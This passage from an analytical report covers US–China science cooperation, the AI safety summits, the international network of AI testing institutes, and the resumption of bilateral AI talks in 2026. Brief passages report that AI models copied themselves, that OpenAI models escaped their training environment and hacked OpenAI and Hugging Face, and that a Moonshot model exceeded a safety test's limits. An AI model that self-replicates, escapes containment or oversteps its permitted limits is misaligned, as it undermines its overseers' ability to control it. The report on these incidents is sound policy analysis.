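In the 1990s cooperation extended to nuclear weapons laboratories. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met their Chinese counterparts to discuss how to guard nuclear material and verify arms control agreements, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated sensors and accounting systems together in Beijing. In May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on American warheads, and the exchanges stopped.

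The Cox Report was probably not the only cause. Less than three weeks before its release, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. China responded by suspending military contacts and arms control talks. American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over the bombing would each have put the exchanges at risk. Scholars at Stanford later disputed much of the Cox Report, but the laboratories did not resume the old programme. Cooperation on nuclear security returned mainly through civilian agencies, and in 2016 the two governments opened a jointly built training centre in Beijing.

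In 2011, Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it obtains an exception. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman the law is named after, cited China's human rights record as well as espionage, so strategic rivalry explains only part of the law. Congress has renewed it ever since, whether relations were improving or getting worse.

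NASA can still join projects with several countries that include China. It can also seek exceptions, but *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis that found the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects. Some contact continues. In 2025 China chose researchers at two American universities, Brown and Stony Brook, to study rock that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon.

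### Two suspensions over Taiwan

The clearest cases of issue linkage concern Taiwan. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022. Three days after she arrived, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and the drug trade, which were unrelated to the visit.

China did not suspend the science agreement, which still had a year to run. It may have chosen other subjects because they mattered more to Washington. President Biden had made climate a priority, and American officials wanted help against fentanyl. If so, a shared interest did little to protect cooperation.

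Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks when they met that November. Military talks and cooperation on drugs did not resume until the two met again a year later, partly because a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 had set relations back. The drug work has since recovered. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries had recently solved multiple cases together and caught dozens of suspects.

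The second suspension came in July 2024, when China halted arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November, after a gap of nearly five years. Taiwan may have been partly an excuse. American officials had already complained that China was not responding to their proposals, and China had long resisted such negotiations, so it gave up little by suspending them. Four months later, the two presidents still agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

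### The science agreement lapses and returns

When the science agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, the Biden administration kept it going, whereas the Reagan administration had let its Soviet equivalent end. The United States and China extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated. It lapsed on 27 August 2024, and they signed a five-year renewal that December, backdated to the day of the lapse. By then the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require the State Department to notify Congress before any renewal, as Ripon Advance's *House passes Barr’s bill to increase oversight of science, tech agreements* (2024) describes.

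The new version is much narrower. It covers only work between governments, whereas China had understood the old one to support universities as well. According to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, it still covers subjects such as climate, oceanography, geology, and the collection of influenza and air quality data, but excludes others, including AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) describes the exclusion as applying to work on "developing" critical and emerging technologies. It is unclear whether research meant only to make AI safer would count as developing it.

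The United States also obtained rules on exchanging data and a clause against arbitrarily detaining or intimidating researchers. Such a clause would have seemed odd in 1979 and suggests how far trust had fallen, but the two governments still agreed on it. Narrowing the agreement may have saved it by giving the Biden administration an answer to critics who feared that China would gain sensitive technology.

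Little government cooperation seems to have followed. After the text became public in April 2025, CSIS described such work as "highly constrained" and expected no quick change. It blamed the narrower scope, the spread of export controls in both countries, and American cuts to science funding. The cuts were not aimed at China in particular. A new rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped grant holders from passing money to partners in any foreign country, including allies. China's 2021 Data Security Law had also made cooperation harder.

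The agreement runs until August 2029. Xinhua listed eight outcomes from the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, including an AI dialogue and an incident channel, but the agreement was not among them. The governments thus chose to discuss AI through a new arrangement rather than the agreement, from which they had excluded it less than two years earlier.

### What investigations did to research

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics. That August the NIH asked universities to look for foreign funding that scientists had failed to disclose. By July 2021 the NIH had investigated at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them over money or activities in China.

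*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of senior American life scientists: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with other foreign partners but nobody in China.

Newer papers have had less time to attract citations, so the drop for researchers with Chinese ties has to be measured against a comparison group. A year's papers by researchers with Chinese ties earned an average of 384 citations in 2015–2018 and 147 in 2019–2021, while the comparison group's average fell from 114 to 48. Researchers with Chinese ties kept 38% of their earlier average and the comparison group kept 42%, so the average for those with Chinese ties was about 9% lower than if it had fallen at the same rate as the comparison group's. After adjusting for differences such as earlier productivity, Jia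 and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5%. The number of papers in the main medical database fell by only about 2%.

The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and researchers did not make up for it by working more with other countries. Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the group with Chinese ties, they would have made up only 0.6% of it. Researchers at universities with publicly reported investigations also did no worse than those elsewhere, so most of the effect probably came from people nobody had investigated. Some of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed felt they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because a mistake on a form might now bring intense scrutiny. Citations to researchers with Chinese ties may have fallen because other scientists became reluctant to cite them, rather than because their work got worse.

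Funding also fell for US-based scientists who worked with Chinese colleagues. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists across science and engineering who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

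Many scientists with Chinese ties changed topics, which on average protected their funding. Changing topics did not help those in the most affected fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, and did little for junior scientists or those of Asian descent. The lower funding among scientists with Chinese ties may reflect fewer applications rather than more rejections. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a study of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, found that fear of investigation discouraged experienced researchers from seeking federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science.

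Tension can also change who enters a field. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publication records to compare changes between groups during the years of rising tension. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate and 4% less likely to stay in the country after finishing one. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%. Flynn and colleagues argue that formal policy cannot fully explain these declines and that perceived hostility contributed to them.

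The study found no similar fall in output among researchers in China. But Jia and colleagues found that the fields that suffered most in the United States also grew more slowly in China. Both results could be right, since the first concerns individual researchers and the second concerns a field's total output. Neither gives American officials much reason to expect restrictions to hurt mainly China.

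The pandemic makes all these estimates less certain, because China closed its borders for nearly three years. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) still attributes the decline in joint American and Chinese papers more to politics than to the pandemic. The border closure affected European scientists too, but according to CSIS, their joint publications with Chinese colleagues kept growing while those of American scientists declined.

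### What a full break cost after 1914

American and Chinese scientists have reduced their cooperation but not ended it. The best evidence of the harm a real break would do comes from the First World War, which divided most of the leading scientific countries into the Allies and the Central Powers. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, which kept the two sides apart well into the 1920s.

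*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of references to recent work from the opposing camp in the First World War fell by about 85% relative to references to work from home. References to foreign work from the same camp fell less. Scientists probably did not know about the other camp's new work, rather than leaving it out for political reasons, since they continued to cite that camp's prewar research.

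Iaria and colleagues measured the effect of this by comparing fields that had relied on the other camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on the other camp's research, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

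The war disrupted science in other ways, and Iaria and colleagues checked whether many of these explained their results. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they accounted for how heavily the war hit each country. They also found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at unusual rates.

The most useful finding for AI may be that scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. If a few laboratories produce most of the important work on AI safety, losing contact with them could do more harm than a fall in the number of joint papers would suggest.

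In 1916, American biochemists did not know about German work. An equally severe break in published science is unlikely today, because a researcher in Shanghai can download an American paper within minutes of its release. But scientists may still not know about research that companies or governments in the other country keep to themselves.

### Why governments may behave differently

These studies can estimate the effect of tension because they follow thousands of scientists, some with Chinese ties and some without. The American and Chinese governments have only one relationship, and nobody can observe how it would have developed without the tension.

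Governments can also stop and restart cooperation more quickly than scientists do. China ended its climate talks with the United States in a day and restarted them three months later, whereas a scientist who fears prosecution may drop a Chinese partner, move to a new topic and never return to the old one. The slow decline in joint research therefore does not imply that official cooperation will decline slowly or be as hard to restore.

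Publication records also leave out most of what safety institutes would exchange, such as unpublished test results and access to models, so a drop in joint papers is little evidence of a drop in those exchanges. The studies also measure only the harm from the NIH investigations. The investigations may have prevented some loss of valuable research, and a government that believed this might accept a 10% fall in citations in return. Nobody has measured that benefit well enough to compare it with the harm.

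Research ties affect governments indirectly. Official talks on a technical subject need people who understand it and preferably know their counterparts, and many of those people first meet as students or co-authors. If fewer Chinese students earn American doctorates, both governments may have fewer such people to call on in 10 or 20 years.

### How AI safety researchers keep working together

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

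Staying in first place is limited evidence of resilience, because China has many more AI researchers than Britain and could remain first even while joint work with Americans was shrinking. The data also end before the AI safety institutes existed and only months after the United States introduced its broad chip controls, though they do show that the China Initiative did not stop this work.

Researchers in the two countries can often keep working together because they need little from their governments. Two people who already know each other can share code and drafts online and publish the result openly, which usually keeps it outside export controls. A university, company or foundation can pay for the work if a federal agency will not. Colleagues in a third country can host meetings or join the project. CSIS suggests that universities could also publicly adopt the principles of the 1979 agreement,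 such as openness and reciprocity, now that the agreement no longer covers them.

Scientific cooperation depends on what the law and universities allow. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would stop researchers from using federal grants to collaborate with foreign adversaries and many other countries, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. The proposal cites the Wolf Amendment as an example but would apply more broadly. Zhang points out that it would cover multinational projects as well as bilateral ones, so a single Chinese participant could force American grant holders to leave a large consortium. Critics also fear that research under the rule would lose its exemption from export controls.

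In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson says that researchers in China lead the world in many aspects of making and testing the materials he studies, and that losing direct contact with them would drastically harm his work. The public submitted nearly 500,000 comments on the proposed rule. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88% opposed it. The rule would also give political appointees more power over grants in general, so not all of the opposition concerned China.

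Congress has blocked the Office of Management and Budget's proposed grants rule until 11 December 2026. According to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a society of biologists, the National Science Foundation has removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on the proposal, but other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal.

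In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to a list of institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that 88 of the 130 institutions on the list are Chinese. Fudan matters to AI safety because its researchers reported in 2024 that two AI models could make working copies of themselves, a danger that Western and Chinese scientists had jointly warned about.

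The budget office's rule would control how researchers spend federal money, so an American could still work with Fudan on a privately funded project. A bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced in May 2026 would restrict much of that privately funded work too. As Zhang describes it, the bill would bar anyone with a federal grant from any work with institutions on the government's restricted lists while the grant lasted, no matter who paid for the work.

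## AI safety summits and the institute network since 2023

The American and Chinese governments, along with more than 80 other countries, endorsed the same declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Three months later, the White House proposed to stop federally funded researchers from working with foreign adversaries. International meetings on AI have continued through a trade war, a change of government in Washington and a dispute over Greenland, so their record helps to separate the effects of rivalry from those of new policies.

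### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain made the dangers of the most advanced models the main subject of the first summit, in November 2023, and invited China despite strong criticism. Chinese officials could attend only some of the meetings. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

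China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. Its reasons are unclear. Chinese and American officials had discussed AI in Geneva a week earlier, so China was not avoiding the subject.

The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to define levels of risk at which they would take safety measures. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that two more Chinese companies joined in 2025. Another 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese version of the commitments, which an industry alliance drew up under the guidance of a government ministry. The commitments spread among Chinese companies even though the Chinese government had not signed the Seoul statement.

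France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, energy use and wider access to the technology. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and told the meeting that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

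A year later both countries signed the summit declaration in New Delhi. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations behind it when India released the text. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89, including Russia and Ukraine, as well as the United States, Israel and Iran. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran by the end of that month.

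The declaration was easy to sign. In most of it, governments "take note of" voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for building trustworthy AI. One of its seven themes is "secure and trusted AI", but the word "safety" does not appear. Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" probably made the declaration more acceptable to an American government that disliked regulation. In Seoul, companies had promised to say when a model would be too dangerous. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes their new promises as covering evidence of how AI is used and how it affects jobs.

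The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants it to focus on participation by all countries, including developing ones, and on making AI governance work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, in charge and set aside almost 6 million francs. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

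### The conferences on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate conference series in 2023 on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its texts are not binding either, but governments that sign them accept principles for their own armed forces. The table compares signatures at both series.

| Meeting | Endorsements | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
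| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 states | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 at one count | Yes | Yes | Yes |

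The Hague text was a general call to use military AI responsibly. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* notes that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to it. The 2024 version was more specific. DW reported that it included the need to keep AI from helping terrorists and others obtain weapons of mass destruction. China did not endorse the 2024 version. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

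At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. More signed later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories. They accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several people at the meeting blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, saying that uncertainty about the relationship made some countries hesitate. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) links that uncertainty to fears that the United States would annex Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. The Spanish list gives this explanation some support, because Poland and the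 three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are missing from it. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text, as did Denmark.

Other explanations for refusing the A Coruña principles do not depend on tension between allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each country feared limiting itself more than its adversaries did. The US government had also adopted a military AI strategy that emphasised speed. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) quotes the government's view that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes this has reason to refuse the principles even if it has good relations with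 all other governments.

The United States and China declined to endorse the text on weapons at the A Coruña meeting but endorsed the text on AI's benefits at the New Delhi meeting. The meetings took place two weeks apart, and relations among the United States, China and Europe barely changed in that time. The two countries probably responded differently because of what each text required of them. Signature counts are therefore a limited measure of cooperation, as the New Delhi text gained the most supporters but was the least demanding.

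Even the A Coruña text left out the hardest subjects. According to RSIS, the final document omitted three of an expert commission's recommendations: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. It is unclear whether there will be a fourth REAIM conference.

### How the Network began

The institute network grew out of the Seoul summit, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. The United States was the first chair, and the American and British institutes did most of the organising. Adan and colleagues wrote just before the meeting that the network was more a gathering of separate bodies than an organisation in its own right, and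 that it had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions.

They also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Companies had agreed to share these models with the American and British governments partly because those governments had influence over the companies, and information about the models might leak from a member with weaker security. The Network therefore began with joint exercises on models that were already available.

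In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had published. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it should have relied on a text it was given. None of these is especially sensitive. The purpose was to learn whether institutes in different countries could run a test in the same way.

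Singapore led a larger exercise the following winter. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried two published models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They checked whether the models would violate privacy, help with violent or non-violent crime, or infringe intellectual property, and whether users could bypass their safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people reviewed them. The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some types of harm than others, so a safety result in English is weak evidence of how a model behaves in another language. The automatic grader did not always agree with the human reviewers.

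A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The testers were more interested in finding flaws in the tests than in ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still immature.

The reports on the second and third exercises list participants from the other nine members but none from the United States. Joint testing therefore continued without the country that had chaired the founding meeting. This would have been much harder if the exercises had depended on unreleased American models.

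### New names in London and Washington

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Labour government, which was in office both before and after the change, may have wanted to please Washington, though it had already complained in Paris that the summit neglected national security.

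The British institute did not shrink. Singer and colleagues put its annual budget at £50 million in mid-2025, and it now reports £66 million, although the two figures may not cover the same spending. It also kept testing unreleased models. But its remit no longer included discrimination by AI systems, which was a loss for anyone who considered that a safety problem.

The American institute's first director resigned soon after President Trump took office in January 2025. The institute became CAISI that June, and Singer and colleagues observed that it kept many of its core functions.

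The Network lost funding when the Trump administration largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development in early 2025, as part of a general retreat from foreign aid that had little to do with AI. About $11 million had been pledged for the Network's research at its founding, and $3.8 million of this was to come through the agency.

### The Network drops "safety"

By the time members met in San Diego in December 2025, the two institutes that had done most to organise the Network no longer had "safety" in their names. The Network dropped the word too, becoming a network for "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents trust in AI as a way to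 encourage adoption and unlock economic benefits.

The San Diego talks produced eight points of agreement, published in February 2026. Participants agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The unresolved questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* are more revealing. Members and companies did not agree on whether a test should always rest on a theory of how the thing being measured could cause harm. The answer seems to be yes for a body that tests models to prevent disasters, but it is less obvious for one that measures models for many purposes.

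CAISI announced the same agreement in more political terms. Besides promising to keep advocating for American interests, it said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation aimed to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". This is less of a break than it sounds, because CSIS had urged the previous administration to use the Network to influence European rules, and most governments join international bodies partly for their own benefit. But saying so publicly makes it harder for other members to present the Network as neutral.

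Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first full guidance, *Best Practice*. It builds on a draft from NIST and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but they may need to prompt them differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators trying to find the most a model can do may rewrite the prompt several times, as long as they record each change and its effect. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, as the Network had run into problems with automatic grading in its own language tests.

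The guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people with harmful tasks more than an internet search would. It also omits propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. Much of the evidence about the most serious dangers comes from these kinds of tests.

### Protection or loss

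The name change may have allowed the network's work to continue. The Trump administration associated "safety" with regulation and left dozens of international organisations in January 2026, but it stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and continued testing frontier models. All ten members remained, and they published more detailed guidance under the new name than under the old one.

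The less favourable reading is that the Network gave up safety as a purpose when it dropped the word from its name. A model's test score is not enough to decide whether anyone should release it, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret results. If members discuss only how to measure, and never which results should worry a government, the Network could produce excellent methods without making anyone safer.

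I'd be inclined to give the first reading more weight for the national institutes and the second more weight for the Network's public documents.

The British and American institutes have changed their names but still study cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Network's guidance is narrow, but so was its pilot exercise in 2024, before it dropped "safety" from its name. Members may have started with the tests that were easiest to agree on. The AI Security Institute says members will next pay particular attention to agents. Guidance that also covered deception or the breaking of safeguards would be evidence against the idea that the Network has lost its purpose. Nobody can know whether the United States would have left if the Network had kept its old name.

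### Why China's safety body is outside

China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as equivalent to the institutes elsewhere. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign in June 2025 that it had its own staff or budget, and its website seemed to be only in English. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members do test models, for instance to see whether they give advice on making dangerous chemicals.

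The association did not exist when the Network formed, but that alone does not explain why it is not a member, because American officials already worried about how China might misuse AI. But the Network has not admitted anyone else since 2024. India announced an institute in January 2025 and hosted a summit a year later, and it is not a member. Rivalry makes China especially difficult to admit, but it cannot explain why the Network has not admitted other countries.

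Adan and colleagues argued for including China in some form, partly because it develops models close to the frontier. They suggested that China could become a non-voting associate, or that individual Chinese scientists and research centres could join particular projects as observers. If a short project went badly, the damage would be limited to that project.

The objections are that members might have to withhold sensitive results, and that it is unclear how far the association speaks for the Chinese government. US policy has since added obstacles. The Beijing academy is on a US trade restriction list, and CAISI, which describes its role as countering authoritarian influence, would find it hard to welcome a Chinese body. By contrast, Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on finding weaknesses in models, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations.

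Observer status for China would be easiest to defend for general guidance, since the Network releases it publicly. China might still decline. In a document for its launch, the association proposed the United Nations as the central forum for governing AI, with safety institutes in a supporting role.

### Three explanations and the dates

Rivalry between the United States and China explains China's exclusion from the Network better than it explains who signed at the summits. China signed neither Seoul text in 2024, shortly after the two governments had begun talks on AI. It then signed in Paris, where the United States and its close ally Britain refused. If rivalry had decided who signed, the two powers should have split most when relations were worst, yet both signed in New Delhi after the tariff war of 2025.

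A change of priorities in Washington fits the American decisions much better. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration three weeks after Trump took office, and renamed its AI safety institute within months. The new administration also changed its approach to allies and rivals at the same time, as one would expect from a change of policy.

American politics caused only part of the shift. France had planned a broader summit before Trump returned to office. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Each host has chosen themes that suit it, and India, a large country with few frontier developers, naturally prioritized access to the technology. The summits would probably have moved away from catastrophic risks under a different American president too, though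 perhaps less far.

The evidence for friction among allies is strongest at A Coruña, where delegates mentioned it themselves. That friction had little visible effect on the Network. Eight days after the conference, with the Greenland dispute still fresh, the Network published its points of agreement, and Denmark's European partners and the United States were still working together in Seoul that July. Technical staff can agree on how to grade a test without asking their leaders to endorse anything in public. But published guidance is also what members can most easily share. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers, which interrupted access to the models but did not affect the guidance.

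## Government talks on AI between the United States and China

Because China is outside the Network, most official contact between American and Chinese AI officials takes place in direct talks, which have been rare. The two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another until September 2026. Between the two meetings, a new American president took office, and the two countries fought a tariff war and agreed to a truce.

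### Geneva, Lima and two years without talks

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the meeting as specialised work on AI risk, while China treated it more as a way to stabilise relations, as it had with earlier climate talks. If so, the AI talks were vulnerable from the start, since China had suspended the climate talks in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan.

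The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The meeting went ahead even though Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars the same day.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. Neither government had been planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by agreeing.

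No second round of AI talks followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while the technology advanced so fast.

No single cause explains the whole gap. Biden was still president for its first eight months, so the change of government cannot be the only reason. The tariff war began only in 2025 and paused that autumn with a truce reached in Busan, South Korea. The two governments then took another six months to agree to new AI talks. The Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation probably contributed, though the administration later reopened the talks without giving up that view.

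### The talks reopen beside a trade negotiation

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) still described the dates as undecided.

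According to Quartz (2026), the United States was also considering that summer whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open models, and Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their most capable ones. The Chinese limits would give the US government more reason to talk, because its testers now download these models freely.

Officials first made contact at meetings of the G20 group of large economies. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there.

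By then, each country had had an AI accident. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of a safety test. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) cites these incidents as a reason to talk, but advises readers to expect little because earlier engagement between the two governments produced mostly frustration.

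Relations over AI were getting worse. In their warning about distillation on 8 September, American agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York.

The talks were mainly about trade, not AI. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) puts the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, at the top of the agenda. The truce had capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%, after they had briefly exceeded 100%. The Americans also wanted more rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion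 as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

The talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to economic officials. This gave the talks powerful sponsors, since Scott Bessent and He Lifeng were already preparing the leaders' summit. It also put AI into the same negotiation as tariffs and minerals, where either government could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

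After the meeting, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work.

### The agreement in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. The next morning Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position and his officials' private diplomacy did not fully match. She also listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the week.

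The two governments then announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement used "AI". The White House also said the next exchange would take place by November, while China said it would take place in November.

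Kratsios set a limit on the new dialogue almost at once, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An incident channel fits within that limit because it does not restrict what either country may build.

AI was part of a larger package. The leaders also agreed on a framework to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended the truce until 10 January 2027. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

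### New chip controls before Shenzhen

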